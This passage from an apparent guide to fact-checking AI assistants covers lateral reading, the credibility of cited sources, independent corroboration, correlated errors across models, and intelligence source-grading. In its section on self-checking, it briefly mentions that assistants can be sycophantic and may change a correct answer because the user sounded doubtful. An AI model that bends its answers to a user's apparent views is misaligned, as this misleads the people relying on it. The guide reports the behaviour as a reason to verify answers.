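The fact-checkers differed from the students in many other ways, so this comparison did not show that lateral reading caused their success. A later field study, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), gives better evidence. High school teachers gave six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading and related strategies, and Wineburg and colleagues compared their students with similar students in ordinary classes. Among the 499 students, those who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online material. Neither study involved AI assistants, but the task is the same once someone opens an unfamiliar page that an assistant cited.

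Czech Radio found that ChatGPT and Copilot had both cited the site prvnizpravy.cz in answers about why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits. According to the broadcaster, the Czech army's secret service had identified the site as spreading Russian disinformation, and some internet providers had blocked it when Russia invaded Ukraine. The method would help in such a case because a reader was unlikely to learn this from the site itself.

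A search done for lateral reading may now return an AI summary above the results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the summaries above search results did worse. A checker reading laterally should therefore skip the summary and open the pages below it.

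A source can also be good for one claim and poor for another. When RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The Kremlin's site is the right place to find the Russian government's official position. But these pages left out the constitutional changes that had allowed Putin to remain in office, and a reader needed to know about them to understand the answer.

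### How credible the cited pages are

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) measured both how credible the cited pages were and whether they supported the answers, which other studies usually treat separately. In the second half of 2025, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, with web search turned on, on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. The claims covered health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and used a language model to compare the answers with the cited text.

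| Assistant | Credible sources, % of rated sources | Low-credibility sources, % of rated sources | Claims with support in the cited pages, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 2.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4 | 2.0 | 84.5 |
| Perplexity | 86.3 | 0.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0 | 1.1 | 74.1 |

The low-credibility figures count individual sources, which makes them look more reassuring than figures for whole conversations. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and as a result 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5% for Perplexity, which cited about six. About 130 citations in answers about the war in Ukraine went to disinformation sites, roughly three-quarters of them connected to Russian propaganda outlets. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) suggests that the problem persists.

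An assistant may cite a bad site to refute it, so a citation doesn't always mean that the answer relies on the site. Vykopal and colleagues found that, overall, low-credibility sources supported at most 1.4% of any assistant's claims. But when Qwen Chat did cite a low-credibility source, such sources supported about 60% of the factual claims in the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the user's attitude matters. They wrote some prompts as a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim, and others as a believer who wanted to confirm it. For GPT-4o, the share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% with the fact-checker's prompts to 2.7% with the believer's. For GPT-5 it rose from 1.9% to 2.2%, and for the other two assistants it barely changed. The margins of error overlap in every case, so the experiment shows a small effect at most. Neutral wording is still sensible because it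 takes no extra effort, but it won't protect anyone from bad sources.

The choice of claims probably made the assistants look better than they would on most questions. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and about 89% of the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. Fact-checkers will rarely have covered a local planning dispute or a new product.

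### When the answer gives no source

If an answer names a publisher but gives no link, the checker can search that publisher's site. She should not rely on an assistant's statement that the site has nothing relevant. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had no information from RTP on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject.

If an answer names no source and the user asks for one, the assistant will look for a page that fits the claim. If the claim is false but someone has repeated it on the web, this search may well find that page. The page also does not show where the original claim came from, because the assistant may have produced the claim from training and found the page only afterwards.

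A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a supporting page comes from the assistant or from an independent search. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's claims are false, and that it can find a supporting page for 95% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones. When it produces a page for a claim, the chance that the claim is false falls only from 5% to about 3%. If an independent search would support 95% of the true claims but only 15% of the false ones, finding support that way would lower the chance to below 1%.

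The checker should therefore look for a source herself, and phrase her search as a question that leaves the answer open. For example, claim 7 in the SPJ example says that the society wrote its first code in 1926. A search for "SPJ wrote first ethics code 1926" could easily lead to the ABC News story "For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code", which seems to support the claim. A search for "who wrote SPJ's first code of ethics" is more likely to show that the society borrowed its 1926 code from newspaper editors. If a careful search finds nothing either way, she has not shown that the claim is false, but she has no basis for relying on it.

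### Chatbots limited to one archive

Some news organizations have tried to avoid bad sources by building chatbots that search only their own published work. The Washington Post launched Ask The Post AI in November 2024, using its articles since 2016, and the Financial Times built a similar tool called Ask FT. These chatbots cannot retrieve a propaganda site or a Reddit thread, and the publisher can prevent invented links by checking each one against its list of articles.

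The restriction does not stop the model from misstating an article or adding something from training, and not everything in the archive is suitable as a source. The assistants in the EBU and BBC study could search the whole web, but many of their failures involved the broadcasters' own material. The outdated vaccine story came from the BBC. Gemini's answer about Musk's salute used a satirical segment from Radio France as evidence, and assistants cited comments from the user forums of ARD, a German broadcaster. A publisher can reduce these problems by excluding satire and forums and prioritizing recent articles, but someone has to label the archive well enough first.

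An archive also has gaps, and a model may draw the wrong conclusion from them. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity about Musk's salute, Perplexity found nothing on GPB's site, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The best response in such a case is to state that the archive doesn't contain the answer. Even when it does, the reader learns only what one publisher has reported, including any uncorrected mistakes.

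## Finding a second source that is independent

Any single source can be wrong, so journalists look for a second. Corroboration is support for a claim from another source. It is most valuable when the two sources are independent, meaning that one could be wrong without the other being wrong too. Someone checking an AI assistant's answer can collect agreeing statements in seconds, but telling whether they are independent is much harder.

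### The two-source rule

Newsrooms write the two-source rule less strictly than its reputation suggests. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to cross-check information wherever possible, because "two or more sources are better than one". In exceptional cases, Reuters will publish news from a single anonymous source who is trusted and has direct knowledge of the situation, but such stories need special authorization. The Associated Press, an American news agency, requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous, and editors should hold the story while reporters try to reach others (AP, 2024). *Accuracy*, from the American public broadcaster PBS, says producers generally need at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record for breaking news or controversial assertions, and should never assume that generative AI output is accurate.

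The Canadian Journalism Foundation found the codes of several major news organizations imprecise about the two-source rule. It also noted that a reporter's two sources may now be two blogs. PBS's rule excludes such pairs by requiring that the sources be "independent", a word that AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* also uses. Without that requirement, a reporter could satisfy the rule with two people who had heard the same rumor.

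*The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2006) required AP journalists who wanted to use another outlet's anonymously sourced story to try to get it on the record, or at least confirm it through AP's own sources. If they had only rewritten the story, readers might have taken AP's version as confirmation of the original.

Many people associate the two-source rule with the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Time's *Woodstein Meets Deep Throat* reports that Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein checked every fresh fact against at least two sources. Even so, they made a serious mistake on October 25, 1972, wrongly reporting that Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of Nixon's re-election campaign, had told a grand jury that Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, had access to a secret campaign fund.

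Perry's *Watergate Case Study* describes how weak the several confirmations the reporters thought they had were. Sloan had been elliptical with them. An FBI agent confirmed Haldeman's name but got the first name wrong. A source in the Justice Department agreed to say nothing if the story was right and to hang up if it was wrong. Bernstein took the source's signal as a confirmation, but a year later the source told an editor that he had given the signal for a denial.

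Haldeman was involved with the fund. Ben Bradlee, then the Post's executive editor, recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that Sloan could deny the story because it depended on what he had told the grand jury. The reporters had good evidence for the general story, but the Post printed a more specific claim. A checker can make the same mistake with the answer about the SPJ's ethics code. Even if ten articles confirm that the society revised its code, that doesn't confirm that the new code bars articles drafted by AI.

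The FBI agent and the Justice Department source were also responding to a version of the story the reporters had put to them. A source who supplies a fact without hearing it first gives better evidence than one who only confirms it. This matters even more with AI assistants, since they can be sycophantic.

### When one source is enough

Reuters holds that the best source on an event is generally a Reuters journalist or camera that witnessed it. AP accepts a single anonymous source in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that its accuracy is not in question. Applying this exception to an AI assistant would be dangerous, because a model can produce a detailed false statement as easily as a vague one.

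A first-hand document can also be enough if the claim is about the document's contents. The approved text of the SPJ's code settles claim 4, about articles drafted by AI, and news stories about the code would add nothing. But a document doesn't prove that everything in it is true. If the society's minutes recorded a 93% vote, they would show what the society counted, but the count could still be wrong. To rule out a miscount, a checker would have to find the ballots or someone who had counted them separately.

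### One agent behind the case on Iraqi weapons

Circular reporting occurs when information from one source reaches people through several channels and seems to come from several sources. A well-documented example is the case the United States made, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a research organization that publishes declassified documents, a key part of that case rested on one agent, known as Curveball. He had arrived at a German refugee center in 1999 and brought himself to the attention of German intelligence. The public did not know about him or that his credibility was already in serious doubt.

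A commission appointed by President George W. Bush found that the several American agencies that accepted the claim about biological weapons had relied on the same man, so their agreement was less reassuring than it would normally be. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the commission called this reliance, and the failure to scrutinize his claims, the "primary reason" that the CIA and other agencies misjudged Iraq's biological weapons programs. He also influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that the commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's suspected weapons.

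Even a claim traced back to Curveball may not have originated with him. The American case treated him as someone with direct knowledge, but his German handlers described his information as often vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Curveball Saga*.

News coverage did not always check the official case independently. According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation, a source for Judith Miller's New York Times stories about Iraqi weapons was heavily invested in regime change. The Times later admitted that it had perhaps relied too heavily on a single source.

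Godler and colleagues suggest that journalists judging a group's findings ask whether several lines of evidence lead to the same conclusion, and whether the group's members are different enough to rule out a shared bias. The American agencies' claim about biological weapons would have failed the first test. An outsider in 2003 could not have discovered this by counting the officials who repeated the claim, because the government kept its origin secret. A user comparing two AI assistants has a similar problem, since she can't see whether both learned a claim from the same text.

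### What a second source adds

A simple calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose a checker has 200 claims, half of them true, and a source that affirms 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. The source will affirm 90 true claims and 20 false ones, so a claim it affirms has a 90 in 110, or 82%, chance of being true.

A second, independent source with the same record will affirm 81 of those 90 true claims and 4 of those 20 false ones. So 81 of the 85 claims that both sources affirm, or 95%, are true.

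Suppose there is a 60% chance that the second source only repeats the first. On average, it repeats 54 of the 90 true claims and 12 of the 20 false ones that the first source affirmed. It judges the other 36 true claims and 8 false ones independently, and affirms 32.4 of the true ones and 1.6 of the false ones. Both sources therefore affirm 86.4 true claims and 13.6 false ones, so a claim they both affirm has an 86% chance of being true. The second source has added 4 percentage points, instead of the 13 it would have added if it were fully independent.

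Adding more sources of this kind hardly helps. If there is a 60% chance that all the additional sources repeat the first, the claim is 87% likely to be true when three sources agree and 85% likely when ten do. The probability falls because independent sources sometimes miss a true claim. Ten independent sources with this record would all affirm a true claim only 35% of the time, so complete agreement among ten is a sign that they may be copying.

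The possibility of copying does not, however, weaken disagreement as evidence. A source that only repeats another never contradicts it, so if the second source rejects the claim, the checker knows that it did more than copy. In the example, the chance that the claim is true then drops from 82% to 36%, just as it would if she had been certain from the start that the sources were independent.

An assistant's claims are usually more likely to be true than false. If 5% of them are wrong, agreement from an independent source with the same record lowers the risk of error to 1.2%. Agreement from a source that has a 60% chance of repeating the assistant lowers it only to 3.6%, while a contradiction from either source raises it to about 30%. A quick check that isn't fully independent can therefore give a useful warning when it contradicts the assistant, but its agreement is poor grounds for confidence.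 People commonly use four such checks on AI assistants.

### Asking the same model again

A model can give different answers to the same question because the software usually picks each next word partly at random. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. A user can use the variation by asking a question several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Researchers call this repeated sampling.

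Asking a model the same question several times can expose an unstable guess, but not a mistake the model makes consistently. Suppose the question is when a treaty took effect. If hardly any of the model's training texts gave the date, the model may produce one date 30% of the time and spread the rest of its answers over many others. The chance that five answers all match is about one in 400, so asking five times will almost certainly expose the guess. But if many of the training texts gave the same wrong date, the model might produce that date 95% of the time, and all five answers would match in 77% of cases.

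The share of errors that are consistent therefore limits how much the method can help. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's claims are false, and that half of these are unstable guesses and half are consistent mistakes, which the model repeats as steadily as its true claims. Five matching answers lower the risk of an error to about 2.6%. Fifty would lower it no further, because the remaining errors are ones that the model repeats.

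Raising a model's temperature makes its answers more varied, but they still come from the same training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that code written by a model varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve the problem, and it was worse in models trained further with human feedback, as assistants commonly are. The study measured variety in code and did not test factual accuracy, but it gives little reason to expect that a higher temperature will turn one model into several sources.

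If the assistant searches the web, its answers may match only because it found the same page each time. In that case, the checker should evaluate the page and ignore the number of matching answers.

### Asking the model to check itself

Users often ask an assistant whether it is sure, or tell it to check its answer for mistakes. This can work when the evidence is already in the conversation. The check may reveal that the assistant's figures do not add up to the total it gave, or that it misread a passage the user pasted in. It is much less likely to reveal an error the assistant learned in training, because the assistant is checking its answer against that same training.

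Kim and colleagues tested how accurately models judge other models' factual answers. They took multiple-choice questions that many models had answered, used the judge model's answers as the answer key, and scored the other models against it. When the judge and another model had chosen the same wrong option, the key counted it as correct. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and the effect tended to be larger for models from the same company. Judges also underestimated stronger models, because their keys marked some correct answers as wrong.

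A model that judges itself in this way is the extreme case. If it repeats its answers, it will award itself 100%, whatever its real accuracy. In practice, an assistant sometimes changes its answer when a user asks whether it is sure, but it may do so only because the user sounded doubtful, even if the first answer was right. A changed answer is a reason to look for evidence, but it does not show which answer is correct.

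Self-checking becomes more useful when the model has to fetch something it did not produce. In the experiment on invented links, models removed nearly all their dead links once they had a tool for opening links. Whether a page opened didn't depend on what the model had learned, so the result was new evidence. A user can get a similar benefit by asking the assistant to find the original document and quote the relevant sentence, as long as she then opens the document herself.

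### Asking another company's model

A model from another company seems more like a second source, because different people built it. Kim and colleagues checked whether such models make different mistakes, using two public leaderboards that publish models' answers to standard tests. One, run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

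Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the models picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair of models | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Choosing a different company helped only a little. On Helm, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. On Hugging Face the difference was about 7 points, and using the same underlying architecture added about 8 more. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues cite separate work by Goel and colleagues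 that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Sometimes nobody outside the companies can tell why two models agree. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got the same 22% or so of the test questions wrong, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A user who asked both would, in effect, have consulted only one source.

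These figures probably overstate the problem in some respects. Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong option that two independent people might both choose, so random choice is a low baseline. An answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which had to choose from a list. Assistants that write their own answers have many more ways to differ, but if they search the web, they can also read the same misleading page.

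A user cannot judge from the table's percentages how far to trust two models that agree, because the percentages leave out how often both are wrong. Suppose each of two models answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they pick the same answer 60% of the time, as on Helm. An answer they agreed on would then be right 92% of the time. That is still better than the 80% for one model alone, but the risk of error is about four times as high as it would be with independent errors.

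In the same example, disagreement would expose 70% of the first model's errors, compared with 93% if the errors were independent. It would also raise some false alarms, since the first model would be wrong in about 58% of disagreements. The checker would therefore need other evidence to decide between the two answers. This is still worthwhile for a check that takes a minute. A figure like the 70% can be used as the share of errors caught in the inequality for deciding whether a check is worth doing.

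Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. By this measure, the 20 firms were equivalent to only five or six independent ones. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because some resumes are a poor fit. But the models' ratings also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, and if the human ratings were right, real differences between applicants don't explain that.

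### Finding a web page that agrees

A web page can be much better evidence than another chatbot's answer. A court's website, for example, does not depend on any language model for the date of a ruling. But a page that agrees with an assistant's answer may share an origin with it in three ways.

A page that supports an assistant's claim may be the origin of that claim, because the model learned from it in training or the assistant retrieved it. Finding it then helps the checker trace the claim but doesn't add a second source. The page and the assistant may also both depend on something else, such as a press release or a wire story.

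An AI model may also have written the page, as was probably true of some pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's sample. An AI-written page that names no sources is about as independent as a second chatbot, but the reader doesn't know which model wrote it or what instructions that model had. If it came from the same model as the answer she is checking, she has only asked that model again. A false claim can also start with one assistant, be published by someone, and then be cited by another assistant that retrieves the page.

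Checking when the page was published can help. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a page that an archive saved before then is very unlikely to be chatbot text. But an older page can still be the source of a model's mistake, because developers may have included it in the training data.

Shared mistakes are a more reliable sign of a common origin than shared facts. If two pages give the same wrong date for a treaty, or misspell the negotiator's name in the same way, they probably share a source, whereas the correct date may have reached each page separately. Kim and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared models only on questions that both got wrong. A checker can apply it by searching for an odd detail, such as a figure with a missing qualification, instead of the main claim.

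The best second source is one whose author had separate access to the facts. If an assistant gives a company's revenue, a checker learns little from finding the same figure on a business blog. The company's audited accounts would be better for most purposes, since an error in the assistant's training data could not have changed them.

### Combining models with human judgment

Intelligence analysts who use generative AI could try to avoid shared errors by combining several models with human judgment. Kim and colleagues' results support part of this approach. Two models catch more mistakes than one, and it makes sense to choose models with different architectures. But the most accurate models, which analysts will prefer, were also the most likely to share wrong answers. An agency that treated agreement among four models as confirmation from four sources would repeat the mistake made with Curveball.

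Human judgment could add more. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were. More varied responses aren't necessarily more accurate, and creative tasks are very different from intelligence reports. But people can also draw on evidence that the models never had, such as an interview or a site visit.

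However, an analyst's judgment is independent only if she forms it before reading the model's answer. If she reads a fluent draft first and agrees with it, the draft may have led her to the same mistake. This is most likely when she is short of time, because checking an argument takes longer than accepting it. She can protect her independence by writing down her estimate and main evidence before she consults a model. When two analysts work on the same question, one could work without AI until both have reached a conclusion. This takes more work than asking another model, so it is best kept for questions where a shared mistake would have serious consequences.

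### A test for independence

To judge whether two statements are independent, the checker can ask whether one error could explain both. She should try to name the error, because the vague possibility that everyone might be mistaken would rule out every source. If she can name a specific and plausible error, such as a wrong date in a press release, she knows what to look for next.

Claim 7 in the SPJ example is that the society wrote its first code in 1926. If a second assistant and a blog post about the history of journalism both agree, one error could explain all three statements. The society adopted a code in 1926, and somebody could have assumed that it also wrote it. The assistants could have learned that mistake from the same texts, and the blogger could have taken it from an assistant. The three statements together are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

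The error also suggests where to find better evidence. If the society wrote the code itself, the same text should not appear in another organization's earlier records. A dated copy of the American Society of Newspaper Editors' code would settle the question, because later confusion about the word "wrote" could not have affected its text.

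## Grading the source and the report separately

Once a checker has traced a claim and looked for a second source, she needs a way to record what she found, especially if someone else will rely on it. Intelligence officers use grading systems such as the Admiralty Code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An officer who passes on a report gives it a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The analyst who receives the report may know little about where it came from beyond a grade such as B2.

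### The two scales

The wording varies slightly between manuals. The two tables paraphrase a full version given in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

| Letter | Source reliability | When an officer gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | He has no doubts about the source, whose record is spotless |
| B | Usually reliable | He has minor doubts, but most of the source's past information was valid |
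| C | Fairly reliable | He has real doubts, but the source has been right before |
| D | Not usually reliable | He has serious doubts, although the source has sometimes been right |
| E | Unreliable | The source is neither trustworthy nor competent and has a record of bad information |
| F | Cannot be judged | He has no basis for a judgment |

| Number | Information credibility | When an officer gives it |
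|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm the report, and it fits what else he knows |
| 2 | Probably true | Nobody has confirmed it, but it fits what else he knows |
| 3 | Possibly true | Nobody has confirmed it, and it fits only some of what he knows |
| 4 | Doubtful | It is possible, but he has no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Other information contradicts it |
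| 6 | Cannot be judged | He has no basis for a judgment |

F and 6 come last on their scales, but they are not the worst grades. A new informant gets an F because nobody knows his record, and he may turn out to be excellent, whereas an E source is known to have a bad record. In experiments by Mandel and colleagues that Icard describes, people gave F and 6 probabilities between those they gave the favorable grades (A to C and 1 to 3) and those they gave the unfavorable ones.

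The boundary between 4 and 6 is unclear. In the version above, a report gets a 4 if it is possible and the officer has no other information on the subject. Under a NATO standard from 2003, a report gets a 6 if its information is completely new and the officer can't compare it with anything known about the target. Two careful officers with different manuals could give the same report different numbers.

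Suppose a dock worker tells an officer that a freighter has left port. The report is graded A1 if the worker has been right for ten years and both a satellite photograph and the harbor's records show an empty berth. It is graded B2 if the worker has occasionally been wrong and nobody else has reported the departure, but the ship was due to sail that day.

If the worker with the perfect record reports the departure, but a photograph taken an hour later shows the ship still at the dock, the report is an A5. A known fabricator's report of the departure is an E1 if the photograph and the records both show that the ship has gone.

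The code has separate scales for the source and the report because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. A single grade might give the A5 and E1 reports the same middling score, although they call for different responses. With the A5 report, the officer should ask the worker what he saw and check the time on the photograph. With the E1 report, he can rely on the photograph and the records and give the fabricator's word almost no weight.

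The two grades also change for different reasons. The letter applies to a source across reports, while the number applies to a single report and can change as soon as new evidence arrives. NATO therefore tells officers in its doctrine to consider reliability and credibility independently.

### How officers assign the grades

In practice, officers seldom grade the source and the report independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), whose results Icard summarizes, analyzed 695 pairs of grades from two US intelligence corps on field exercises. The letter and the number matched in rank, as in B2 or C3, in 87% of them, and B2 alone made up 75%. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible pairs, including A5 and E1.

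A matching pair can be correct. Reliable sources usually provide credible information, so B2 should be more common than B5. But the officers had particular trouble judging the information. Their numbers differed from the instructor's solution about 49% of the time, compared with 15% for their letters. Research by Miron and colleagues in 1978 suggests this may be because graders use the source's reliability to judge the report's credibility, but not the reverse.

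Officers may also have a personal reason to choose B2. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that applies the philosophy of testimony to intelligence work, quotes Irwin and Mandel (2019), who call B2 the "accountability sweet spot" because it marks a report as valuable without making the officer look overconfident or uncritical. If three-quarters of all reports get the same grade, the grade can't help an analyst choose between them.

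### How readers interpret the grades

Readers have trouble with the code too. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) gave US Army captains two tasks. In the first, they decided which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given, for example, an A3 report about one and a C1 report about the other. In the second, they assigned a probability to each rating. A captain who picked the camp with the A3 report should also have given A3 a higher probability than C1.

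In a third of cases, the two answers conflicted, or were ambiguous because the captain had given both codes the same probability. The vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. So interpretations differ between readers, and the same reader may also interpret a code differently from one task to the next.

Samet also measured how much each grade influenced the probabilities. Icard reports that for 35 of Samet's 37 officers, credibility accounted for about 77% of the judgment and reliability for 23%. Icard concludes that intelligence services should use a single credibility scale and adjust the rating up or down for the source's reliability. He also favors fewer levels, since people tend to sort the grades into favorable, neutral and unfavorable groups.

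A later study found a more even balance. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) recruited 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British), then repeated the experiment with 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. About 62% of the analysts already knew the scales, compared with 13% of the non-experts.

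Each participant saw six codes, one at a time, with no report attached. For each code, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely such information was to be accurate, how informative and trustworthy it would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, and the number made more difference when the source was rated reliable.

Kelly and colleagues compared A5 with E1 to find out which grade people weighed more heavily. The analysts rated E1 information as slightly more likely to be accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This difference did not appear in the milder comparisons, A3 with C1 and C5 with E3, or in any of the non-experts' accuracy ratings. Kelly and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Samet's because his officers saw plausible intelligence reports, while their own participants saw only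 codes.

The result was close, but E1 should have won easily if 1 means that independent sources have confirmed the information and 5 means that other evidence contradicts it. The participants may have treated the code as two equally important scores and forgotten what each one measures. The experiment may have encouraged this by describing a 1 as "completely credible" rather than "confirmed".

Both groups tended to judge trustworthiness by the source, even though the question asked about the information. The analysts rated the code with the better letter as more trustworthy in all three comparisons, and the non-experts did so in two. A checker who asks "is this trustworthy?" may therefore judge the publisher instead, so "how likely is this to be accurate?" is the safer question. It is also closer to what people act on, since in both groups the accuracy rating predicted whether someone would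 use the information, whatever the code.

Kelly and colleagues also tested a finding that Mandel and colleagues published in 2023. When researchers asked analysts about the same code twice, their answers had seemed more consistent when the letter and number matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Conflicting grades could plausibly be harder to interpret, and the finding, if confirmed, would have given officers a reason to avoid them.

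The new study did not confirm that result. The 2023 scoring method tended to give lower error scores to pairs of answers near either end of the scale, and A1 and E5 attract extreme answers. Kelly and colleagues used a method that mildly penalizes extreme answers and found that both groups were most consistent on partly matching codes such as A3 and C1, while the analysts were least consistent on fully matching codes. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, they found much the same pattern.

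The new method has its own bias, so these results don't prove that matching codes are hard to read. Kelly and colleagues also compared codes that should attract equally moderate answers. Answers to the matching code C3 were significantly steadier than answers to E1, but not than answers to A5. The researchers consider it an open question whether matching codes are hard to read.

### Turning two grades into one judgment

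The analyst who receives a B2 report still has to decide how likely it is to be true, and the code does not tell her how to combine the grades. *From Unreliable Sources* treats this as a basic flaw and proposes Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(claim | report) = P(claim) × P(report | claim) / P(report)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true, given that the source has reported it. The essay interprets credibility as P(claim), the prior probability, or how probable the claim was before this report arrived. It interprets reliability as P(report | claim), which statisticians call the likelihood, or the chance that the source would make the report if the claim were true. P(report) is the chance that the source would make the report whether or not the claim is true, so it also depends on how often the source reports things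 that haven't happened.

Suppose the dock worker who gave the A5 report would report the departure 80% of the time if the freighter had left and 2% of the time if it had not. If "improbable" means a prior probability of 5%, his report raises the chance that the freighter has left to 68%. If it means 1%, his report raises the chance only to 29%. The analyst would probably act on the first figure and hesitate over the second, but the officer could write A5 in both cases.

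The source matters just as much. Suppose a poor informant would report the departure 50% of the time if it had happened and 30% of the time if it had not. His report would raise a prior probability of 5% to only 8%.

*From Unreliable Sources* links some well-known intelligence failures to analysts leaving out half of this calculation. Analysts who believed reports of mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq trusted the sources and gave too little thought to how implausible the claims were. In 1973, Israeli intelligence made the opposite mistake and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

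The Bayesian interpretation doesn't fit the code perfectly. A rating of 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, which is evidence about the claim, not a prior probability. The essay criticizes NATO's standard for mixing the two. An analyst may also count the source's reputation twice, for example if an officer rates a report 2 mainly because he trusts the source, and she then raises her estimate because the source is rated B. The many matching pairs in Baker and colleagues' data suggest that this could happen often.

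NATO's 2003 standard based a source's letter grade on its past reports, but many sources have given too few reports to produce a meaningful percentage. A source may also be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. If the grade depends on the share of true reports, an adversary can exploit it by having a double agent pass on many accurate but trivial facts and then one damaging lie. *From Unreliable Sources* notes that the standard doesn't distinguish first-hand sources from second-hand ones, although errors can enter each time information is passed on.

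Sources with poor letter grades can still support a strong conclusion. The essay gives the example of two people who are asked for a seven-digit code that neither can remember, and who both guess the same number. If neither copied the other, and the number isn't a familiar one such as a taxi company's, the chance of their guesses matching is one in ten million. Each source would deserve an E on this question, but their agreement is very strong evidence.

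### Probabilities or simple grades

Irwin and Mandel proposed that evaluators express their judgments as probabilities. The main argument is that the words in the code mean different things to different people. Icard cites a study by Johnson in which the probabilities officers gave ranged from 4% to 80% for "possible" and from 10% to 99% for "probable". The average for "probable" was 51%, lower than the 62% for "possible".

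Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, made a similar complaint decades earlier, in a text the CIA has since released. He objected that "possibly true" sits in the middle of the code's scale, as if it meant middling odds. Almost anything is possible, so the phrase doesn't belong there.

Probabilities have practical advantages too. An analyst can use them in Bayes' theorem or the inequality for deciding whether a check is worth doing. An agency can also test them by counting how many of the claims an officer rated at 80% turned out to be true. It can't score "usually reliable" this way until someone decides what share of true reports the phrase stands for.

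Simple grades still have advantages over probabilities. An officer under time pressure can assign one in seconds, and he may have no basis for choosing 70% over 80%. The grades F and 6 let him say that he has no basis for a judgment, whereas an officer who must give a number may write 50%, which looks like an estimate. A reader who sees only "70%" also can't tell whether it reflects a good source with an odd story or a poor source with a plausible one.

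A checker can grade the source and the evidence separately, as the code requires, and then state a rough probability for the claim. Readers then get an overall estimate and can see the grades it is based on.

### Describing sources in words

American intelligence agencies also use written descriptions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, sets the rules in numbered directives. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) covers finished assessments, in which analysts draw conclusions from many reports. The Admiralty Code, by contrast, mainly labels single incoming reports.

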